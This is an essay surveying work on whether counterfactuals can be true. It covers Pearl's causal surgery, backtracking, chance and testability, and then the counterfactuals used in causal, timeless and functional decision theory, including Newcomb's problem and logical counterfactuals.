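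The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. In one, somebody offers you a bet that no law is broken, then a bet that the initial state is what you think it is. Under Gallow's theory, you should accept each bet. But the theory has no model for a single bet on both, so it gives no recommendation. Schwarz also asks whether this means nobody could ever represent the whole causal structure of the world. In another objection, he states the laws slightly more weakly, so that all the variables fit into one model. It then follows that if you had bet that some past event never happened, you would have won.

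Gallow answered several of the objections in the comments, but the one about the combined bet is hard to rebut. For the question about Oswald, a small miracle seems a smaller problem, because people who ask what would have happened in Dallas don't care exactly how Oswald came not to pull the trigger.

### If Gore had been president on 9/11

Sometimes people do care how the antecedent came about. A commenter on the essay gave the example of Al Gore being president on 11 September 2001. When people discuss what he would have done, they imagine he won the 2000 election and took office in January. Surgery on who was president that day instead leaves George W. Bush president on 10 September and makes Gore president the next morning, with nothing causing the change.

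The ordinary meaning requires backtracking, which means letting the past of the imagined case differ so that the antecedent could have come about. The commenter also gave an abstract version, in which some cause X is 0 and makes each of 10³⁰ tiny variables 0 as well. If we ask what would have happened had their average been 1, the natural answer is that X would have been 1. With surgery, we have to set all 10³⁰ variables separately, and X remains 0.

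Schwarz mentions a similar case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which a dam bursts and sweeps away several cars on the road below. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died. But if we remove the cars by surgery after they have driven onto the road, it also follows that there would have been an inquiry into their disappearance.

Another commenter replied that the only problem was how to put the question into English. Someone with a causal model of American history could intervene on the design of the Florida ballot, rather than on 11 September, and then let events run forward. The first commenter thought the problem went deeper, and that Pearl had correctly analysed "if A were *made* to happen by outside intervention", which is a different claim from "if A were to happen".

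I think this is right, though it doesn't undermine Pearl's method for questions about interventions. We can usually get the ordinary meaning by moving the surgery to an earlier event, but the method doesn't determine which event to choose. So even if everyone agrees to use Pearl's method, a speaker's sentence alone doesn't determine Yudkowsky's fixed computation.

Researchers have since tried to add backtracking to causal models. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* keeps every equation and changes the background variables, which should stay close to their actual values. In *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues object that Pearl's scenarios are often too far from what has been observed to be feasible, and they allow backtracking where necessary. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that one can move smoothly between allowing and forbidding backtracking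 by choosing which variables to hold fixed.

This freedom can change the answer about Kennedy. Suppose there was a conspiracy and Oswald shot Kennedy. If we account for Oswald not shooting by changing his state of mind, the backup shoots Kennedy. If we instead remove the conspiracy, nobody shoots him. To choose between these changes, we have to say which is smaller, and this is Lewis's old problem with closeness.

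### When the equations leave room for chance

Often we know only the probability of an effect. Suppose that in a large trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. Mary took the drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it?

Pearl deals with such cases by adding a hidden "response variable", which represents how each patient would respond to either option. If half the patients recover only with the drug and the other half only without it, Mary would not have recovered. If half always recover and the other half never do, she would have. Both explanations fit the trial perfectly. On Pearl's view, there is a fact about Mary that we don't know. The statistician Philip Dawid has argued since 2000 that we have no good reason to believe in such facts, and that without them the counterfactual is meaningless.

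Beckers looks for a compromise. He agrees with Dawid that a model should contain only variables that stand for real properties, and he proves that adding such variables can't make some simple models deterministic, even if the underlying world is. Suppose a system has three fundamental states, 1, 2 and 3, and an effect that copies the state. We record only whether the state is 1. When it isn't, the effect might be 2 or 3, so our model involves chance. To remove the chance, we need another variable that separates 2 from 3. Beckers requires that the variables in a model can be combined freely, so the new variable must also be able to take different values when the state is 1. But that would divide state 1 in two, and we assumed it was fundamental.

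Beckers rejects the obvious reply, that we should have recorded the state itself, on the grounds that nobody has a rule for choosing variables that doesn't assume the conclusion. One could also reject his demand that variables combine freely, but he has a broader reason for doubting that a deterministic model is always available. Nobody has decided exactly which microscopic states count as a civil war or as inflation, so there may be no precise deterministic model for such concepts.

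Beckers then gives a way to evaluate counterfactuals without response variables, provided that the model includes every relevant cause. If a variable's direct causes are the same in the imagined case, it keeps its actual value. If they differ, we use the model's ordinary probability for its value given the new causes, regardless of what actually happened. Mary's chance of recovering without the drug is therefore one half. Beckers proves that this method agrees with two other recent proposals, one of them his own, on all the common kinds of question.

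The answer about Kennedy is still 0.34, because in that model whether there is a conspiracy and whether Oswald shoots fully determine whether Kennedy is shot. Suppose instead that the backup fails to shoot one time in ten, purely by chance. Even somebody who knew every fact about 1963, including the conspiracy, could then say only that Kennedy would have been shot with probability 0.9. Yudkowsky's computation would return a probability instead of a yes or no. Beckers notes that his approach is close to Edgington's, and she seems to be right that in cases like this there is no further fact to know.

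### What experiment could we perform?

Dawid also objected that nobody can test counterfactuals directly, since no experiment can both give Mary the drug and withhold it. In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012, but dating from 2007), Shpitser and Pearl reply that experiments can determine the probabilities of some counterfactuals but not others. They give a complete method for telling which ones, given the causal graph.

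They mention that experiments can always answer one kind of question, in which the cause is either present or absent. Imagine a large number of presidential visits like the one to Dallas. An experiment that stopped Oswald every time would find that someone shoots Kennedy in 1% of them. This includes 0.5% of visits in which Oswald wasn't going to shoot and someone else does. Ordinary records give this figure, because stopping Oswald makes no difference in those visits. The remaining 0.5% must come from visits where he was going to shoot, which make up 1.49% of the total. The answer is (0.01 − 0.005) / 0.0149, or 0.34 again, and the experimenters don't need to find out whether there was a conspiracy. If Oswald could miss, this calculation would not be enough, because his hitting Kennedy would be further evidence.

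Experiments alone can't settle Mary's case, because the two explanations predict the same results in every trial. But if we also assume that the drug never prevents anyone from recovering, we can conclude that Mary would have recovered without it. Shpitser and Pearl argue that this answers Dawid, because we have to take counterfactuals seriously to find out which ones are testable and what assumptions would make the others testable.

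Their work also meets Yudkowsky's demand for something a programmer could use. *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid* (2022) presents software that takes a causal graph and a question, reports whether the data can answer it, and gives the formula if so. In *Counterfactual Realizability* (2025), Raghavan and Bareinboim work out which counterfactual probabilities experimenters can sample directly, without a calculation like the one above. For example, a coin toss could decide whether people about to take a drug actually get it, which would show how such people do without it. But *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a causal model specifies counterfactuals even when no available experiment can measure them.

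All these methods need many similar cases, and the Kennedy assassination happened only once. A commenter on the essay wished we could rerun 1963 a hundred times to see how often Oswald was the killer, but added that we can't rerun it even once. Experiments on other cases could at best support the equations and probabilities, and detectives would still have to find out whether there was a conspiracy.

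Even with the right equations, the calculation can fail. Aalaila and colleagues simulated two chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow rapidly, and tried to work out from noisy observations what would have happened if the starting point had differed by 0.0001. In one, the Lorenz system, their answers went badly wrong after about 500 time steps even with the true parameters. This happened after about 300 steps with estimated parameters, and after about 10 when they allowed for uncertainty about the parameters. Their estimates of what had actually happened remained accurate throughout. In a model of population growth that wasn't chaotic, the counterfactual answers stayed accurate too.

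The experiment probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the researchers compared their answers with a path that had no random disturbances, whereas Pearl's method keeps the disturbances that actually occurred. Chaos limits which counterfactuals we can hope to know, but a counterfactual can still be true, since the exact equations and starting point determine one path. It is easier to judge whether Kennedy would have survived the motorcade, which depends on a few minutes in Dallas, than who would have won the 1968 election, which depends on five years of events that nobody could calculate.

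## Counterfactuals in timeless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky wanted to compute counterfactuals because choosing depends on them. A person with several options will take only one, so most of the outcomes she considers would follow from actions she will never take. Anyone who builds a machine to make choices has to give it a way to work out these outcomes.

An agent can't reliably compare its options by ordinary inference alone. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky discusses an example from Gary Drescher in which an agent can choose action 6, which is worth 6, or action 7, which is worth 7. The agent knows that it always picks the best action. So when it supposes that it picks action 6, it can correctly infer that action 6 must be worth at least 7, and the comparison no longer shows that action 7 is better. Surgery avoids this problem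 by cutting the choice off from the reasons that would normally explain it.

In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky complained that he had read whole books on decision theory whose authors took the counterfactuals as given and never explained how to compute them. He repeats the complaint in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), an outline of his own theory of choice. He wrote it after Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, gave up waiting for the theory and proposed one himself in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky criticizes causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects one expects to be best. He says its counterfactuals arrive like "mana from heaven", and cites a book by the philosopher James Joyce.

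He also writes the main formula of timeless decision theory (TDT) with the essay's box-and-arrow symbol. Both the essay and the theory use Pearl's surgery, and in both Yudkowsky is impatient with what philosophers write about Newcomb's problem. But these similarities don't show that the essay anticipated the theory, because it contains nothing about surgery on the output of a computation, which is the new idea in TDT. Yudkowsky says in the outline that TDT lay behind several of his earlier posts, but the ones he names are "Causality and Moral Responsibility", "Timeless Control" and "Thou Art Physics", which deal with free will, and not "Can Counterfactuals Be True?".

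### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. You face a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor, who is right about 99% of people, put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to take that box alone. She has already set up the boxes and left, so nothing you do now can change what is in them.

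Someone who follows CDT performs surgery on the act. The predictor acted earlier, so the probability *p* that the opaque box is full stays the same whichever act we consider. In TDT, the surgery is on the output of the computation that produces the choice. The predictor worked out what this computation would produce, so her prediction changes with it. The expected winnings are:

| Surgery on | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
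|---|---|---|
| The act | $1,000,000 × *p* | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 |
| The output | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |

If the surgery is on the act, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. If the surgery is on the output, taking one box is better by $979,000, and it would still be slightly better if the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time.

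The ordinary conditional probability, the first of the two formulas that end the 2008 essay, also gives the one-box answer, without any counterfactual. Given that you take one box, the opaque box is probably full. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, which chooses the act that would be the best news. Yudkowsky rejects it because of a case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. Smoking would be bad news because it suggests you have the lesion, but giving it up would not prevent the cancer. So he needs a counterfactual, as he did for Oswald, but one in which the prediction changes with your choice and the lesion does not.

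### The calculators on Mars and Venus

Your choice has no effect on the predictor, so Yudkowsky has to explain why the prediction may change. He argues that Pearl's own rules require this.

Suppose a factory on Earth makes two calculators, sets both to multiply 123 by 456, and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. You inspected every part before they left, but you haven't done the multiplication. Under Pearl's rules, if neither of two events causes the other and you know everything about their common causes, learning about one should tell you nothing more about the other. Yet if you hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you know what the one on Venus shows. To keep the rules, we have to add a variable for the result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each calculator.

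Yudkowsky thinks your choice and the prediction are in the same position. Someone might know exactly how your mind and the predictor's mind work without having calculated what you will choose. That person would still expect the prediction to match the choice, so the graph needs a variable for the output of your computation. The rule in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* is to choose the action A that maximises

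Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O) is how much you value each one. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), presents this as a simple extension of existing causal models.

The calculator example shows that we need variables for results we haven't worked out. But the example is about learning a result, while the formula is about changing one. Learning what the calculator on Mars shows tells us what the one on Venus shows, but not what it would show if 123 × 456 were 56,089. Yudkowsky moves from learning a result to changing it by treating the new variable like any other variable in a causal graph, where surgery makes sense.

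The answer to Newcomb's problem also depends on how the predictor works, not just on how often she is right. A commenter on a related post imagined a predictor who predicts your choice from the colour of a dot on your forehead, which has always matched what people choose. She doesn't work out your computation, so changing its output wouldn't change her prediction, and you should take both boxes.

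### Three places to operate

Anna Salamon (2009) showed in *Decision theory* that Pearl's method leaves open which variable to change. It could be the agent's physical action, as in CDT, the circuitry that turns what the agent senses into what it does, or the output of the algorithm that this circuitry runs, as in TDT.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that evaluates its choices by imagining a different action will take both boxes. An agent that imagines different innards will take one box, because a predictor who scanned different innards would have made a different prediction. An agent that imagines a different output of its algorithm will also take one box. Salamon separates innards from output with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the other player runs your algorithm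 on a distant machine and cannot examine you. Your innards have no effect on that machine, so an agent that imagines different innards will defect. An agent that imagines a different output will cooperate, because both players' actions change together.

The same choice can reverse the answer about Kennedy. Suppose conspirators studied Oswald, correctly foresaw that he would shoot, and therefore sent no backup shooter. They would have sent one if they had foreseen otherwise. If we change only Oswald's act, their forecast stays the same, there is no backup, and Kennedy lives. If we change the output of Oswald's decision, the forecast changes too, and the backup shoots Kennedy. As with Ann and Bob, both procedures are fixed and use the same facts about 1963, and the 2008 essay gives no reason to prefer either.

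### Choosing the procedure that wins

Near the end of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky criticises philosophers who take counterfactuals as fixed. He regards counterfactuals as unobservable constructs that "we can construe in whatever way generates a winning decision theory".

Counterfactuals can still be true or false on this view, because the output of whichever procedure we pick depends on the world. The criterion also partly replaces the essay's appeal to what is "reasonable". We have reason to reject a procedure on which the Sun would have exploded if Oswald hadn't fired, because it is a poor guide to action.

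But the criterion identifies the counterfactuals that are useful to someone making a choice, which may not be the ones people mean when they talk about Oswald. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where a person can see that the box meant for the million is empty. By the normal rules of English, if she took only that box, she would get nothing. Schwarz says that facts about which agents get rich in the long run don't affect what this sentence means. He allows that if the predictor is very reliable, we can also read the sentence in a backtracking sense, on which she would have got the million.

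Yudkowsky's criterion also leaves open who decides what counts as winning. He describes an agent that follows CDT until 7 a.m. and then asks which theory it would do best to adopt. It sees that predictors who examine it after 7 a.m. will respond to the change, so it adopts TDT for them. It keeps CDT for predictions made earlier, because changing now can't affect those. However often it reconsiders, it will approve of this mixture. Yudkowsky used this case to object to Drescher's proposal that agents choose a theory by asking which one they would benefit from using. The objection applies equally to his own criterion, because an agent needs counterfactuals to judge what would benefit it, which is Leong's circle again.

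A commenter on the outline found a case where TDT seems to lose. You submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma against TDT programs that can't identify their opponent. Under TDT, their best move is to cooperate, so a CDT program scores 6 by defecting, while a TDT program scores 5. Yudkowsky replied that his theory isn't meant for this case, because it is for problems where your payoff depends on your decision and not on the algorithm you use to reach it. The restriction is fair, but it means TDT wins only on a selected class of problems. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes imagining an intervention that makes a whole population follow one theory, then measuring how well people do. This makes the standard explicit, but applying it requires a counterfactual.

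### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented a successor to TDT, usually called FDT. FDT treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that computes which of its possible outputs would have the best results. Its counterfactuals are about what would happen if that function's output were different. In the 2008 essay, the fixed computation is the procedure we use to evaluate a counterfactual, rather than the function that makes the choice.

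When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that both "subjunctively depend" on it. Two calculators working out 6,288 + 1,048 are related in this way even if people and aliens built them independently on opposite sides of the universe. The colours of two pink calculators in Paris and Tokyo are not related in this way, because buying a green one in Paris instead would leave the one in Tokyo pink. A good predictor's prediction depends on your decision function and a lesion doesn't, so someone who follows FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

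Yudkowsky and Soares accuse causal decision theorists of relying on impossible interventions. Suppose the predictor is perfect and Carl, who follows CDT, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. When asked what would have happened if he had taken only one box, he says he would have got nothing, but that would require the perfect predictor to have made a mistake.

They think this leads to terrible choices. Death, who is also a perfect predictor, will be waiting tomorrow in whichever of two cities Carl goes to. For $1, Carl can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict, and letting it decide would give him a 50% chance of survival. But Carl calculates as if where Death is had nothing to do with his choice. By that calculation, he already has at least a 50% chance without the coin, so he turns it down.

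Schwarz denies that CDT requires anyone to imagine something impossible. When we suppose that Carl takes one box, we suppose that his decision function tells him to, not that his body disobeys it. This seems right when the predictor is 99% accurate, since she could make a mistake, though it's unlikely. But the argument doesn't help with the coin, which remains a serious problem for the simple version of CDT that Carl follows.

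FDT also requires reasoning about impossibilities. A function that returns "one box" for a given input cannot return "two boxes" for it, just as 6,288 + 1,048 cannot equal anything but 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this, and reply that in a deterministic world Carl could not have acted differently either. But the function's case seems worse, because it could return something else only if mathematics were different. For Carl to act differently, the past would have to differ or a law of nature would have to fail briefly, and philosophers have methods for reasoning about both.

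Yudkowsky and Soares describe the situations that an agent imagines as tools, like notes on scratch paper, rather than as possible worlds that exist independently of anyone's mind. But their argument against Carl still depends on a counterfactual being true. They contrast his answer with "what we know would have happened" if he had taken one box: he would have been rich. Carl can reply that this is true only if one computes the counterfactual their way.

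### Can anyone write the program?

Logical counterfactuals are claims about what would follow if a computation had a different output. Yudkowsky should be able to tell a programmer how to compute them, by the test in his 2008 essay, but he admitted in 2009 that he couldn't do so in general. The outline mentions gaps in his method for drawing graphs of computations that depend on each other, or that reason about each other without being exact copies. He also says that philosophers' stories supply the causal structure of each problem, and that discovering such structure in general is as hard as building a full AI. So TDT also relies on something he can't explain how to compute in general, although he claims only to have improved on CDT.

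If 123 × 456 had been 56,089, the calculators on Mars and Venus would presumably both show 56,089. But suppose a third calculator is multiplying 246 by 228, which also comes to 56,088. We need a rule for deciding whether its answer would change too.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) tried to supply a method for updateless decision theory, a close relative of TDT that grew out of Dai's proposal. They first considered a graph with a variable for each algorithm. To draw it, a program would have to recognise when two machines run the same algorithm, even if one version is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It would also need a rule, which Soares and Fallenstein did not have, for how a change in one algorithm's output affects others that resemble it without referring to it.

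Their other attempt doesn't use a graph. The program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searching for a proof that some action leads to each one. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the best outcome is to defect while the copy cooperates, but that can't happen, so the program finds no proof for it. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to the second-best outcome, so it cooperates.

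This method can't handle chance, and no real computer can always tell whether a proof exists. It can also go wrong in very simple cases. Suppose we use it to assess the options of another program, which always picks Low. High leads to an outcome worth 3, Medium to 2 and Low to 1. We can prove that this program doesn't pick Medium. In ordinary logic anything follows from a false supposition, so we can also prove that if it picks Medium, the outcome is worth 3. If the search reaches Medium before High, it reports that Medium is best. This is the same problem as in Goodman's butter example, since the proof search treats "if" as the material conditional.

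Soares and Fallenstein report that the error doesn't arise when the program assesses its own choice. If it could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. It would then take that action, which would contradict the first proof, or take another that it could prove just as good. So either the program gets the best outcome anyway or it has no misleading proofs of this kind. This covers the most important case, but it doesn't give a general account of what would happen if a program did something it doesn't do.

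Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that would take any mathematical statement and adjust all of an agent's beliefs to a situation where it was true, but they could not define one. Their formula instead requires somebody to supply a graph of the logical dependencies, and then applies Pearl's surgery to that graph. They call finding such graphs perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. CDT needs a graph too, but Pearl has explained how to learn causal graphs from observations and experiments, and nobody has done this for logical graphs.

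Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a journal, pressed this point. If a mathematical falsehood implies everything, then supposing that FDT tells people to take both boxes implies that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. An agent who supposes that the function has a different output also presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, but arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so her beliefs violate the laws of probability. Schwarz also asks whether changing the function's answer to this problem would change its answers to others.

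He suggests supposing something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They objected that she would still have to imagine that everyone who predicts her real function predicts the new one instead. This objection is weaker when the predictor has examined her, because a different agent would have given that predictor different evidence, as with Salamon's innards, and stronger when the prediction comes from a distant copy that has never had contact with her.

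Schwarz had argued that a person already facing a blackmailer does better by paying a small sum, as CDT advises, than by refusing and being ruined. Some readers who replied agreed with him, and others defended FDT's results. In 2019 a commenter answered that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, nobody who follows FDT will ever be in that position. Schwarz replied that he had meant an imperfect blackmailer. He accepted that selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average, but not that this is the right test. Another reader passed on the suggestion that a person facing blackmail might exist only in the blackmailer's imagination, and Schwarz said he was sure that he himself was real. None of these replies explains how to compute a logical counterfactual.

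Logicians have made more progress on what such claims could mean. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, drop Stalnaker and Lewis's rule that these claims are all automatically true. This lets them distinguish "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised", which seems true, from the claim that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. They add worlds where the laws of logic fail, and a function that selects which worlds matter for each antecedent. A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all the selected worlds. They prove that an algorithm can determine whether any formula is valid in their logic. But the selection function is part of the model, and the logic doesn't specify which worlds a programmer should select when the antecedent is "this program takes both boxes". Yudkowsky could object to this as he did to nearby possible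 worlds.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that Newcomb's problem doesn't require logical counterfactuals. A predictor could do fairly well today by using statistical patterns in people's histories, and Neal thinks that in such cases we should take both boxes. To predict almost perfectly, the predictor would have to simulate your thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so ordinary surgery on the act, which a programmer could compute with Pearl's existing method, can favour taking one box. The argument doesn't support cooperation with a distant copy when each player knows which one it is. For that case, Yudkowsky and Soares still need to say what would happen if a function had a different output.
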